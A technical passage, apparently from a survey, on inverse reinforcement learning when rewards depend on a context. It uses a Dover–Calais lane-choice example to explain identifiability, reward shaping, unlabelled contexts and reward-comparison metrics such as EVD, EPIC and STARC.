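Estimating the policy from demonstrations takes a lot of data. In a five-by-five grid with 50 time steps and five true switches, a version that allows for estimation error found all five switches from 8 million trajectories, but an average of only 3.5 from 1 million and 1.1 from 200,000. It never found more than the true number. The mouse data contain only 238 trajectories.

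The method also assumes that every demonstration switches at the same time steps. This would hold for passengers on one ferry, but not for drivers who reach Calais at different times.

### A switch or a fixed reward that depends on location

If the recorded state includes the car's position, a single fixed reward can explain the border crossing by favouring the left lane at every position in England and the right lane at every position in France. No trip can be inconsistent with this reward, because no position falls under both rules. If the state leaves out the position, the same trips appear to contain a hidden switch in the reward.

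Near the border, a driver with a fixed reward plans for the French road ahead and may change lanes early, whereas SWIRL's driver does not anticipate the new rule. A switching model with foresight, like that of Shehab and colleagues, would also predict an early lane change, so an early change is evidence of foresight rather than of a fixed reward.

To tell the two explanations apart, we need to observe the same place under both rules. Sweden, for example, switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in September 1967. Suppose a driver kept left on five trips through one Swedish junction and then kept right on the next five. The best fixed reward assigns the two lanes equal value and gives these choices a probability of about 0.001. A single switch at an unknown time gives them a probability of about 0.08 if all 11 possible times are equally likely. If the trips had alternated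 between left and right, a single switch would have explained them far worse than the fixed reward.

The mice also pass the same nodes on their way to the water and on their way home, so a fixed reward that depends only on location cannot explain both journeys. But if the state included the time since the last drink, a fixed reward could explain why a mouse goes to the water when it is thirsty and home when it is not. Any context that the recorded history fully determines can be added to the state. The frustrated agent's intention cannot be added this way because it switches partly at random. The number of barriers determines the probability that the agent will give up, but not whether it has done so.

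## What demonstrations can and cannot determine about context-dependent rewards

A reward that depends on location and a reward that switches at the border explain the trips from Dover to Calais equally well, and more trips of the same kind would not distinguish them. A reward is *identifiable* if unlimited demonstrations would determine it under the stated assumptions, apart from a specified ambiguity. A method can still fail to find an identifiable reward if it has too little data.

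### One free number for each state in each context

Suppose we know the driver's policy π in one context exactly, as well as the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Under the maximum-entropy model, the formula used earlier for changing rewards has a simpler version for a fixed one. For any function v of the state, this reward explains the policy:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′) | s, a].

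Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that an agent with this reward follows exactly π and has v as its soft value function. Their proof takes the agent's actual value function V and examines the gap g = V − v. Putting the reward into the soft value equations gives

exp g(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) exp(γ E[g(s′) | s, a]).

The right-hand side is an average, so the largest gap is at most γ times itself and the smallest is at least γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, every gap must be zero.

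The terms in v are reward shaping, and v has one free number for each state. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk numbers, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so n remain free. If two contexts have unrelated rewards, each has its own n free numbers, so a problem with 100 states and two contexts has 200 free numbers.

For example, suppose a driver in Dover follows a long road with many junctions. The state is the car's current lane, and at each junction the driver chooses the lane for the next stretch. The driver chooses the left lane 99% of the time from either lane, and γ is 0.9. Many rewards fit this behavior, including the two below.

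| | Choose left | Choose right |
|---|---|---|
| Choice reward, from either lane | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| Location reward, from the left lane | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Location reward, from the right lane | −4.61 | −4.61 |

Setting v to zero gives the choice reward, which is log π. Setting v to 5.1 in the left lane and 0 in the right gives the location reward. The location reward is zero for the choice itself, but the driver still goes left because the reward at the next step is 5.1 higher in the left lane.

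Some conclusions are the same for every reward that fits the demonstrations. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that using log π as the reward gives the right difference in value between any two policies, even though it may not be the true reward. Shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy that starts from the same states. Under both rewards in the table, always keeping right in Dover is worth 46 less to the driver than always keeping left.

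A method that reports a single reward needs a convention for choosing it. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses a least-squares solution and bounds the error in estimating it from finite data. Economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state, and Kang proves that the policy, transition probabilities and discount factor then determine all the other rewards. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the action with the fixed reward is replacing the engine, which has a known price.

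With several contexts, such a convention can create false differences between them. At the junction where the driver can wait, the lawful lane is worth 6, waiting 4 and the unlawful lane 0. Setting waiting to zero makes the lawful lane worth 2 and the unlawful one −4. If waiting is worth only 3 in Calais, because the drivers behind are less patient, the lanes there come out at 3 and −3. Both lanes appear to be worth 1 more in Calais, although only the value of waiting has changed.

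### Two environments with the same reward

Observing behavior under the same reward but different transition probabilities can remove most of the freedom. Suppose ice in Dover means the car ends up in the chosen lane only 80% of the time. With the choice reward, the driver still chooses left 99% of the time. With the location reward, choosing left now raises the chance of being in the left lane by only 60 percentage points. The gap in value falls to 0.9 × 0.6 × 5.1 = 2.8, and the driver chooses left 94% of the time, so watching the driver on icy days would distinguish the two rewards.

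*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the general condition in terms of shaping. Two environments cannot determine the reward if one shaping function in the first and another in the second change the reward in exactly the same way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, place the matrices I − γ₁P¹ₐ and I − γ₂P²ₐ side by side, where P¹ₐ and P²ₐ are the transition tables of the two environments. Then stack the results for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

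rank of the stacked matrix = 2n − 1.

The matrix has 2n columns, one for the value of each state in each environment. Its rank cannot reach 2n, because adding a constant to the reward never changes the policy.

We can check the condition by hand for the two lanes. On a dry road, a shaping function that is d higher in the left lane than in the right changes the reward difference between the lanes by d and the difference between choosing left and right by −0.9d. On ice, a function that is e higher in the left lane changes the same two differences by e and −0.54e. The changes on dry road and ice match only if d and e are both zero, so only a constant remains undetermined.

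Two drivers with the same reward but different known discount factors can also satisfy the condition on a single road. In tests on a grid of 100 cells, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward up to a constant from two experts whose moves went off course at different rates, and again from two experts with different discount factors.

### Two contexts with different rewards

This result assumes that the reward is the same in Dover and Calais, but the driver's reward differs between them. Checking the rank condition cannot reveal this problem, because the condition depends only on transition probabilities and discount factors.

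Suppose all the Dover trips are on dry roads and all the Calais trips are on ice, and the driver chooses the lawful lane 99% of the time in each. The rank is 3, as required, and exactly one reward (up to a constant) explains both sets of trips. It gives 25.5 more for being in the left lane than for being in the right, and subtracts 18.4 for choosing left. Choosing left therefore has a net advantage of 0.9 × 25.5 − 18.4 = 4.6 on dry roads and 0.54 × 25.5 − 18.4 = −4.6 on ice. This reward fits every trip perfectly but does not depend on traffic law. On an icy day in Dover, a driver following it would choose the right lane 99% of the time.

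With more actions, such a false reward would usually not exist. There are nk equations for 2n unknown values, so the equations are easy to reconcile with two actions but would almost always contradict each other with ten. A contradiction would show that no single reward explains both contexts. The mistake would also be apparent if both contexts had the same transition probabilities and discount factor, because one reward could not then produce two different policies.

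The rank condition still applies within each context. Trips in Dover on dry and icy roads determine the Dover reward up to a constant, and the same kind of data from Calais determines the Calais reward. Learning both rewards this way requires twice as many environments and leaves one unknown constant for each context instead of one overall.

### What a shared part buys

If we know how the two rewards are related, one environment can determine the difference between them. Suppose the reward in context c is r₀(s, a) + β_c f(s, a), where f is a known feature and both contexts have the same transition probabilities. Subtracting the equations for the two policies gives

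log π_L(a | s) − log π_R(a | s) = (β_L − β_R) f(s, a) − w(s) + γ E[w(s′) | s, a],

where w is the difference between the two value functions. If two different values of β_L − β_R both satisfied this equation, subtracting one solution from the other would show that f itself is a shaping term. Otherwise the difference is unique.

On the dry road, let f be 1 for choosing left and 0 for choosing right. A shaping term that changes the difference between choices must also change the difference between current lanes. Since f is the same in both lanes, it is not a shaping term. The difference β_L − β_R is therefore 9.2 whether r₀ rewards locations or choices. But r₀ still has one free number per state. It could also contain any multiple of f, which is why the additive models in an earlier section needed a penalty to divide the 9.2 evenly between the two countries.

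Some sensible features are shaping terms. For example, let f be the current distance to the ferry minus 0.9 times the distance at the next step, where 0.9 is the discount factor. The discounted sum of f over an endless trip equals the starting distance whatever route the driver takes, so drivers who care about f behave the same as those who don't. Without the factor of 0.9, f would measure progress toward the ferry, and drivers who cared about it would hurry. A program can test whether a feature is a shaping term by checking whether the linear equations f(s, a) = v(s) − γ E[v(s′) | s, a] have a solution v.

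This result depends on equal transition probabilities. If roads are dry in Dover and icy in Calais, the trips are consistent with both a difference of 9.2 and a difference of zero, as the false common reward shows.

A stronger restriction makes the whole reward a weighted sum of known features. Trips in a single context then determine the weights, unless some combination of the features is a shaping term. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes at random. With 400 states and an unrestricted reward, the behavior of two experts gave a matrix of rank 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. When the reward was restricted to a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, the experts' behavior determined all three weights exactly, though this result depends on having the right features.

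### A separate constant for each context

Adding 1 to every reward in Calais raises the value of every state there by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Every option gains the same amount, so the driver's choices do not change. We could add a different constant in Dover without changing the driver's choices there either. We therefore cannot tell from lane choices whether the driver would rather be in England or France, even if we know everything else about the rewards.

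This remains true when the context changes over time, as long as the driver cannot influence it. Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967 regardless of what any one driver did. If we add h(c) to the reward in context c, the discounted sum of these additions depends only on how the context evolves, so it is the same for every policy.

Rolland and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call a state variable *exogenous* if neither the agent's actions nor the rest of the state affects its next value. When the state includes such a variable, no number of experts is enough to determine the reward up to a single constant, even if they all share that reward and act in different environments.

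Missing constants often do no harm. In one experiment by Rolland and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid while a random wind pushes it around. Adding experts from environments with different wind patterns gave more information about the reward, but only up to the fourth expert. Although the recovered reward still differed from the true one, it produced the optimal policy under a new wind pattern. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward transfers to a new environment in this way exactly when an expert there would add no information about it.

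### A later agent that can change the context

The constants do matter if someone gives the learned reward to an agent that can choose its context. Suppose a self-driving car can take the ferry from Dover to Calais for a reward of −5, and the true reward gives it no reason to go. A learned reward that adds 1 per step in Calais fits the demonstrations just as well. Under that reward, arriving in Calais at the next step is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which outweighs the −5, so the car crosses. If the learned reward added −1 per step instead, a car in Calais would accept the −5 to leave.

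Shaping that varies with the state causes further trouble. Within one context, the shaping terms cancel from each step to the next. At a crossing they do not, because the last step in Dover subtracts Dover's v and the first step in Calais adds Calais's. A car that arrives in state s′ therefore receives a spurious bonus of

γ (v_R(s′) − v_L(s′)).

If the difference v_R − v_L is 10 at the ferry port and 2 at the Channel Tunnel, crossing by ferry brings a bonus of 9 and returning by tunnel brings a penalty of 1.8. The car could repeat this round trip to collect the net gain, although no demonstrator wanted to do so.

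Demonstrations by people who choose whether to cross the border would fix this. The context would be an ordinary part of the state that actions can affect, and a single shaping function would cover both countries and cancel at the border. Without such data, the car could plan as if its current context would last forever, as most of the switching models in the previous section do, and the constants would then never affect a decision.

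### Unlabelled trips

Without context labels, we first have to determine the policies. Suppose the demonstrations mix two contexts in unknown proportions, and the probability of choosing the right lane at each junction depends on the context. Within a context, choices at different junctions are independent. The table compares the number of unknowns with the number of independent frequencies in the data.

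| Lane choices per trip | Frequencies in the data | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

One or two choices per trip are therefore not enough. Having as many frequencies as unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution, but for three choices Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, supply the guarantee with a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. For each junction, make a table with one row of choice probabilities per context. The *Kruskal rank* I of the table is the largest number such that every set of that many rows is linearly independent. With K contexts, three junctions determine the mixture if

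I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2K + 2.

For two contexts, the junctions' contributions must total at least 6. A junction contributes 2 if drivers behave differently there in the two contexts, so three such junctions are just enough. If drivers behave alike at one of them, it contributes only 1 and the guarantee no longer holds. In the earlier example of fast and scenic roads, only one junction in ten distinguished the two groups of drivers. Such trips can never determine how large the groups are or how strongly each prefers its road.

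Assuming that all junctions are alike reduces the number of unknowns to three, but two choices per trip still don't determine them uniquely. If half the trips come from each country and drivers obey the law 99% of the time, the true reward gaps in favour of the right lane are 4.6 and −4.6. Pairs of choices would occur with the same frequencies if 49% of trips came from the country that drives on the right and the gaps were 9.2 and −3.9. A third choice per trip distinguishes these cases, because two rights and one left would occur in 1.5% of trips under the true rewards but 0.07% under the alternative.

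More contexts require more choices. Allman and colleagues show that 2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 two-way choices per trip are enough for K contexts, so five are enough for four contexts. This holds for almost all values of the probabilities. Identical junctions are among the exceptions because they provide only one frequency per choice. With identical junctions, four contexts have seven unknowns and therefore need at least seven choices. The theorem also requires K to be known.

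The assumption of independent choices also matters, because a single driver who starts in a random lane and then keeps to it 98% of the time also produces trips that are mostly all left or all right. The order of the choices distinguishes this driver from a mixture of two rules. In the mixture, a lone choice that differs from the other two is equally likely at any of the three junctions. With the single driver, it almost never comes at the middle junction, because that would take two lane changes.

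Allman and colleagues show that three consecutive choices are usually enough for two contexts if the context can switch during a trip according to a Markov chain. One exception is a context that is drawn afresh at every junction. The choices are then independent, so a sequence of them is no more informative than single choices.

At best, repeated choices recover a policy for each context, as labels would have. Each policy still fits the same range of rewards as before, and the contexts are now unnamed. The group that drives on the left is easy to identify, but the groups may be harder to name when the context is something like a driver's mood.

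### A hidden context that changes the dynamics

Ignoring a hidden context can produce the wrong reward even when the context changes only the transition probabilities. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample with two routes to a goal. The expert prefers the pleasant route, but in one context that route leads back to the start, so the expert takes the unpleasant one. Suppose the pleasant route works, and the expert therefore takes it, on only 10% of trips. A method that averages over the contexts and bases rewards on how often the expert visits each place then gives the unpleasant route nine times the reward of the pleasant one.

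The researchers tested a similar problem in which one context had probability 0.9, the unpleasant route carried a penalty of 1 and the goal gave a reward of 2. A policy trained on the reward inferred with the context did as well as one trained on the true reward, while a policy trained on the reward inferred without the context did worse. The experiment used the exact probability of each context given the trip, so it shows the benefit of knowing the context but doesn't test how well a method could infer it.

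Behaviour alone cannot tell us whether the reward or the dynamics changed, as with the roadworks in the first section, because the formula at the start of this section yields a reward for any policy under any transition probabilities. Estimating each context's transition probabilities separately helps, but drivers act on what they expect to happen. Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these models infer preferences by assuming that people maximise reward given their beliefs about the effects of their actions. A driver who wrongly expects a queue in the left lane will look like one who dislikes that lane.

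Vuorio and colleagues' paper is mainly about the *imitation gap*, which arises when the demonstrator knows the context and the learner does not. In their standard example, one door hides treasure worth 10 and the other hides a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. An expert who knows which is which opens the right door at once. A learner who copies the experts opens a door at random and loses 45 on average before discounting. Listening first carries a penalty of 1 and, if the sound is reliable, leads to a net gain of 9. Optimal experts never listen, so their demonstrations contain no information about the penalty for listening, and the researchers have to supply it as a prior assumption. The same problem applies to the penalty for waiting at the junction when a car does not know the local traffic rule.

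### Environments that are nearly the same

The rank condition either holds or fails, but real demonstrations determine a policy only approximately. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can be a serious problem, using an example with two states, one of which has a reward of 1. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in one state changes the transition probabilities by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but the experts have so little influence on the next state that their behaviour is also almost optimal for the opposite reward, which is −1 in the state where the true reward is 1.

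The mistake has little effect until the agent's actions affect which state it is in. In a third environment, the agent can stay in the good state or leave it. It stays 66% of the time under the true reward and 36% under the reversed reward.

The icy road example shows that the amount of data needed to distinguish two rewards depends on how much the environments differ. When the car ends up in the chosen lane 80% of the time, the choice reward predicts 99% left choices and the location reward predicts 94%, so about 100 recorded choices would usually be enough to tell them apart. If the ice is so slight that the car ends up in the chosen lane 99% of the time, the predictions are 99.0% and 98.9%, and distinguishing the rewards would take roughly 44,000 choices, even though the rank condition holds in both cases.

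Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the rank with the angles between the two environments' sets of shaping terms. When the angles are small, a change in reward can look almost like shaping in both environments at once. If the angles are large enough for the given error in the fit, the learned reward is guaranteed to work under any transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for errors in the estimated transition probabilities. The second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix measures how close the matrix is to failing the rank condition. With two actions and γ = 0.9, this value must be more than 1.8 times the error.

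### Irrationality in place of a different reward

All these results assume that we know how the driver turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which is any rule that takes a reward and returns a policy. Every reward fits every policy under some planner, since a planner can ignore its input. Observing more environments may not help identify the reward, because the planner can account for behaviour in all of them.

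So with context-dependent rewards, either a change of reward or a change of planner can explain the same trips. The driver might want to keep left in Dover and right in Calais. Or the driver might want to keep left everywhere and plan well in Dover, but in Calais usually choose the option that serves this aim worst.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to rule out the second explanation, absurd as it sounds. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as a planner that always returns the observed policy, paired with a reward of zero. A realistic account of human biases takes a longer program. Their argument is partly informal,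 because program length depends on the programming language, but they make a good case that we have to assume something about the planner that we cannot learn from behaviour.

The maximum-entropy model is such an assumption. It rules out the perverse driver because it always makes better options more likely, but it doesn't rule out less extreme alternatives. Suppose the driver obeys the law 99% of the time in Dover but only 80% in Calais. If the driver chooses equally carefully in both countries, the gap is 4.6 in Dover and 1.4 in Calais, so the driver cares less about the rule in Calais. The driver might instead care just as much but choose with 3.3 times as much noise, perhaps because the roads are unfamiliar. Van der Laan and colleagues point out that it is impossible to separate the scale of the reward from the amount of noise using choices, so they fix the noise by convention. Unrecorded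 obstacles, such as the van in the first section, could have the same effect as noise if they are more common in Calais.

The explanation determines what a self-driving car should do if it could gain 3, on Dover's scale, by using the unlawful lane in Calais. If the driver cares less about the rule, the gain outweighs the gap of 1.4 and the car should use the lane. If the driver is only making more mistakes, the gap is still 4.6 and the car should obey the rule.

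The driver's other choices can help decide between the two explanations. General noise would shrink every gap in Calais by a factor of 3.3, including those for keeping a safe distance and avoiding tolls, while a weaker regard for the traffic rule would shrink only the lane gap. This check assumes that the driver's other preferences are the same in both countries. It also can't distinguish a weaker regard for the rule from the British visitor's habit of drifting left, because both affect only the lane choice. Asking the visitor would probably settle the matter, but only if people report their aims correctly.

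## Testing a learned context-dependent reward

Many rewards fit the same demonstrations, so comparing a learned reward with the true one number by number would count harmless differences as errors. In simulations, where researchers know the true reward, they usually measure how much of it an agent loses by optimizing the learned reward instead.

### The true reward lost

Several studies in earlier sections reported the true reward lost as the *expected value difference* (EVD). For a true reward r and a learned reward r̂,

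EVD(r, r̂) = E[V_r(s₀; π_r) − V_r(s₀; π_r̂)].

Here π_r and π_r̂ are the optimal policies for the true reward r and the learned reward r̂, V_r is value under the true reward, and the average is over starting states s₀.

For a single lane choice, the EVD is 0 if the learned reward favours the lawful lane and 4.6 if it favours the other one. The reward learned from pooled data, 80% of it right-hand, always favours the right lane, so its EVD is 0 in Calais and 4.6 in Dover. The average over trips is 0.92. If Dover supplied only 1% of the trips, the average would be 0.046, the same as the demonstrator loses by breaking the rule once in a hundred choices. Judged by that average, a policy that always breaks the law in Dover would look as good as the demonstrator. The EVD therefore needs to be reported separately for each context.

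The choice of starting states can hide a failure in the same way. With one pooled reward from an earlier section, the car learned to stay in its current lane. On an endless road with γ = 0.9, that policy loses nothing if every test trip starts in the lawful lane, but it loses 46 if the trip starts in the other lane.

EVD also does not measure the size of a preference. A learned gap of 0.01 in favour of the lawful lane scores as well as the true gap of 4.6, although any small inconvenience would outweigh the learned gap.

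### Matching rewards that have no names

When a method infers the contexts itself, nobody knows in advance which learned reward belongs to Dover. The numbers of true and learned contexts may differ too. Snoswell and colleagues handle both problems with a *generalised EVD*. Let true context i have share ρᵢ, let learned context j have share ρ̂ⱼ, and let eᵢⱼ be the EVD of using learned reward j in true context i. The generalised EVD is

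the minimum of Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ, with Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = ρᵢ and Σᵢ wᵢⱼ = ρ̂ⱼ.

The weights wᵢⱼ split the contexts into pieces and pair them with the learned rewards so that the generalised EVD is as low as possible. Suppose Dover and Calais each supply half the trips, and a method learns a keep-left reward with share 0.6 and a keep-right reward with share 0.4. The best pairing assigns all the Dover trips, a share of 0.5, to the keep-left reward. It assigns Calais trips with a share of 0.4 to the keep-right reward and the remaining 0.1 to the keep-left reward, so the generalised EVD is 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.46. A standard algorithm for minimum-cost flow finds the best pairing quickly.

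The measure uses the true rewards to choose the pairing, so it doesn't test whether the method would recognise the context of a new trip. That is scored separately by Snoswell and colleagues, who evaluate the grouping of trips. The measure is also an average, so if a method misses a context with a 1% share, its score worsens by at most 1% of the value lost in that context. Snoswell and colleagues suggest inspecting the individual pairings with a large EVD, which would reveal such a miss.

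### Comparing the rewards themselves

EVD requires solving for a policy, so a bad score may mean only that the solver failed. A good score can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B to C and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C to B. The agent behaves perfectly until A becomes unavailable, then chooses C over B.

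The junction where the driver can wait has the same problem. A learned reward that ranks the lawful lane first but the unlawful lane above waiting has an EVD of 0, yet a car following that reward pulls into the unlawful lane when a lorry blocks the lawful one.

Gleave and colleagues therefore compare rewards directly, with a distance they call EPIC. Its first step removes reward shaping. For a reward r(s, a, s′) that may depend on the next state s′, it computes

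C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, for some function Φ of the state. A higher Φ(s) lowers the first term and raises the third by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The second term cancels Φ(s′) in the same way, and the last removes any constant.

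The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, which makes the scale irrelevant. The distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2).

This distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Mone and colleagues reported 0.71 for single groups on the reacher arm, which is no better than an unrelated reward would score. Their best results for the pusher and the walker were 0.34 and 0.58, which correspond to correlations of about 0.77 and 0.34.

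The distance between two rewards depends on which transitions are used to compute it. In the previous section, a choice reward and a location reward both explained the driver in Dover. After the first step, the choice reward is 2.3 for choosing the left lane and −2.3 for choosing the right, and the location reward has the same values for *ending up* in those lanes. On a dry road the car always ends up in the chosen lane, so the distance over dry-road transitions is 0. Over all combinations of chosen lane and resulting lane, weighted equally, it is 0.71. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering every plausible transition, because one that is impossible in training may become possible later.

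### Successors to EPIC

The reward a neural network assigns to a transition it never trained on may be meaningless. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises this objection to EPIC and proposes DARD, which standardises rewards using the environment's real transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adapts this step to small samples in which many transitions are missing.

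Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with stronger guarantees. One member replaces the reward of each state and action with

E[r(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V is the value of some fixed policy, such as acting at random, and the average runs over the real next states S′. It then divides by the size of the result and measures the difference. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large distance guarantees that some pair of policies produces a large one. EPIC has no guarantee of the second kind.

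In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and true reward lost was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for this version of STARC. Estimates from samples are less reliable. In a continuous robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of 0, while the distance to the opposite reward was 1.71. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but their values meant little on their own. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that almost all rewards are about 0.5 apart under its STARC distance, so a random reward would score roughly 0.5.

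### One distance for each context

Making the context part of the state and computing a single distance over all the data can go wrong in two ways. The first is a false alarm. Demonstrations don't determine the constant added to the reward in each context. Suppose the learned reward for the long road is perfect except that it adds 10 to every step in Calais. The driver still chooses correctly in both countries. But EPIC's standardising step draws its random states from both countries at once and removes only a common constant. With equal data from the two countries, the distance is 0.52, though it is 0 when computed within each country.

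A single distance can also hide a real failure. If 99% of the transitions come from Calais and the learned reward favours the right lane everywhere, the correlation is 0.98 and the distance is 0.1, but the distance within Dover is 1. Gleave and colleagues' bound on the reward lost accounts for this because it is proportional to both the distance and a factor K, which measures how much more often the optimal policies make a transition than it appears in the comparison data. For a driver who stays in Dover, K is about 100 times larger when 1% of the data comes from Dover than when all of it does.

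A drawback of the separate distances is that they don't reflect the scale of each reward. If the learned gap were 4.6 in Dover and 0.1 in Calais, both distances would be 0. Where the maximum-entropy model applies, the fitted gaps should be reported alongside the distances.

Snoswell and colleagues point out that their matching procedure works with these distances in place of EVD, but they doubt that a symmetric measure suits IRL. Learning a lane preference does no harm when the driver has none, whereas learning indifference can do a great deal of harm when the driver does prefer a lane.

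### Tests without a known reward

There is no true reward to compare with for recorded human behaviour, so researchers test predictions on withheld demonstrations. *Held-out likelihood* is the average log probability that the model gives to the demonstrator's choices. For the driver who obeys 99% of the time, a perfect model scores −0.056 per choice and a coin flip scores −0.69. With 1% of trips from Dover, the pooled reward scores −0.097 overall, which looks respectable, but −3.9 on the Dover trips alone.

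*Action matching* counts how often the model prefers the action the demonstrator took. It counts every mismatch equally, whether the model's action is almost as good as the demonstrator's or disastrous. In simulated sepsis treatment, for example, COIRL earned nearly the full value while often choosing different actions from the expert. *Trajectory distance* measures how far the predicted path lies from the recorded one, as Gao and colleagues did in CARLA. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used 35 recorded trajectories to fit a reward and 15 to test how close the model's chosen trajectories came to the human ones. With only 15 trajectories, the test could easily miss a rare situation.

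None of these tests needs a reward. A policy copied directly from the demonstrations could pass all of them.

### Real clinicians' sepsis records

Belogolovsky and colleagues applied COIRL to records from 14,591 real patients, with more than ten four-hour steps per patient. They used 60% of the patients for training, 20% to decide when to stop training and 20% for testing. The context was seven facts about each patient, including age, weight and whether the patient was on a ventilator at the start. The state was one of 5,000 groups of similar measurements, and the action was one of five dose levels of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure.

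| Method | Actions matched on test patients |
|---|---|
| COIRL with a neural network | 83.7% ± 1.0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 73.1% ± 0.8 |
| COIRL with a linear map | 45.2% ± 7.1 |

Two earlier methods had matched 80% and 79% on similar data. Belogolovsky and colleagues take the results as a sign that physicians adapt treatment to the patient's context. The linear map, the only version their theory covers, did far worse than the network.

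The comparison supports learning a reward over copying actions, but it doesn't establish that context matters, because behavioural cloning received the context too. Testing that would require a version of COIRL without the seven facts. The table also lacks a simple baseline. If clinicians gave no vasopressor at most steps, a rule that always predicts none, or one that repeats the previous dose, could score well. The researchers also chose the 5,000 states partly so that clinicians would act consistently within each one, which makes the actions easier to predict.

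Even a perfect match to the clinicians' doses would not show why they chose those doses or whether the doses were good for the patients. A doctor may react to something missing from the records, and the fitted reward would then depend on the recorded measurements instead.

### Four tests of context dependence

Swapping the context is the easiest check. The tester keeps the scene fixed, changes the label from Dover to Calais, and compares the result with a prediction written down beforehand. The lane preference should reverse, and the preference for a safe distance should stay the same. A pass rules out a reward that does not depend on the label, including one that depends instead on some other clue, such as the lane the car is already in.

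Mone and colleagues ran a similar test on the reacher arm. For one goal, they switched between the policies of two learned groups, and the average elbow angle changed from −0.85 to 1.79 radians, close to the averages of −0.92 and 1.96 in the two groups' demonstrations. But each policy came from a separately fitted reward, so the experiment did not test a single reward that takes the context as input. Ma, Xiao and Jiang swapped countries' rules in their questions to language models, but did not use IRL.

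Holding out a combination of context values tests whether the reward has learned the effect of each value or only memorised each combination separately. For the driver, left turns in Calais are a good combination to hold out because copying a neighbouring context fails. Left turns in Dover use the wrong side of the road, and driving straight on in Calais leads to the wrong road. Gui and colleagues tested new pairings of dynamics and goals, using a few expert states from each. Belogolovsky and colleagues tested COIRL on unseen contexts, but in the driving simulator these were new mixtures of the same three sets of priorities, which are easier than a new pairing of discrete values.

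The third test is to change the dynamics and train a new policy on the learned reward. If the new policy succeeds, the reward does not merely record the old policy. Yu and colleagues' maze with a moved barrier is the clearest published example. The test has to cover every context, because the false common reward in the previous section fails only on road conditions that were missing from a country's training data.

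When a learned reward fails a test, the training data may not have been enough to determine the right answer, which is worth checking before blaming the method. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, stress that rewards which explain the same demonstrations can produce different policies under new dynamics or constraints. Picking any one of these rewards is risky, and preparing for the worst of them can be too cautious, so they plan with the average of a bounded set of rewards that fit the demonstrations.

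The last test corrupts some of the training labels. If the two countries supply equal numbers of trips, mislabeling 1% of the trips should shrink the fitted lane gap from 4.6 to 3.9, and mislabeling 5% should shrink it to 2.8. The method passes if the gap shrinks no faster than this, which shows that a few recording errors don't reverse the learned rule. If the gap doesn't change at all, the method is either ignoring the labels or inferring the context without them, and the swap test can distinguish these cases.

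Rare contexts are much more sensitive to label errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 trips come from Dover and the rest from Calais, and 1% of the labels in each group are wrong. Then 99 Dover trips keep their label and 99 Calais trips are mislabeled as Dover, so the fitted gap for Dover is zero.

The closest published experiment tested missing and duplicated labels instead of wrong ones. Mone and colleagues trained Ess-InfoGAIL without labelled examples for three of the pusher's six behaviours, and the match between its groups and the true behaviours fell from 0.90 to 0.74. When they duplicated the labels, as if there were twelve behaviours, the match fell to 0.62.

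### Choosing the number of contexts

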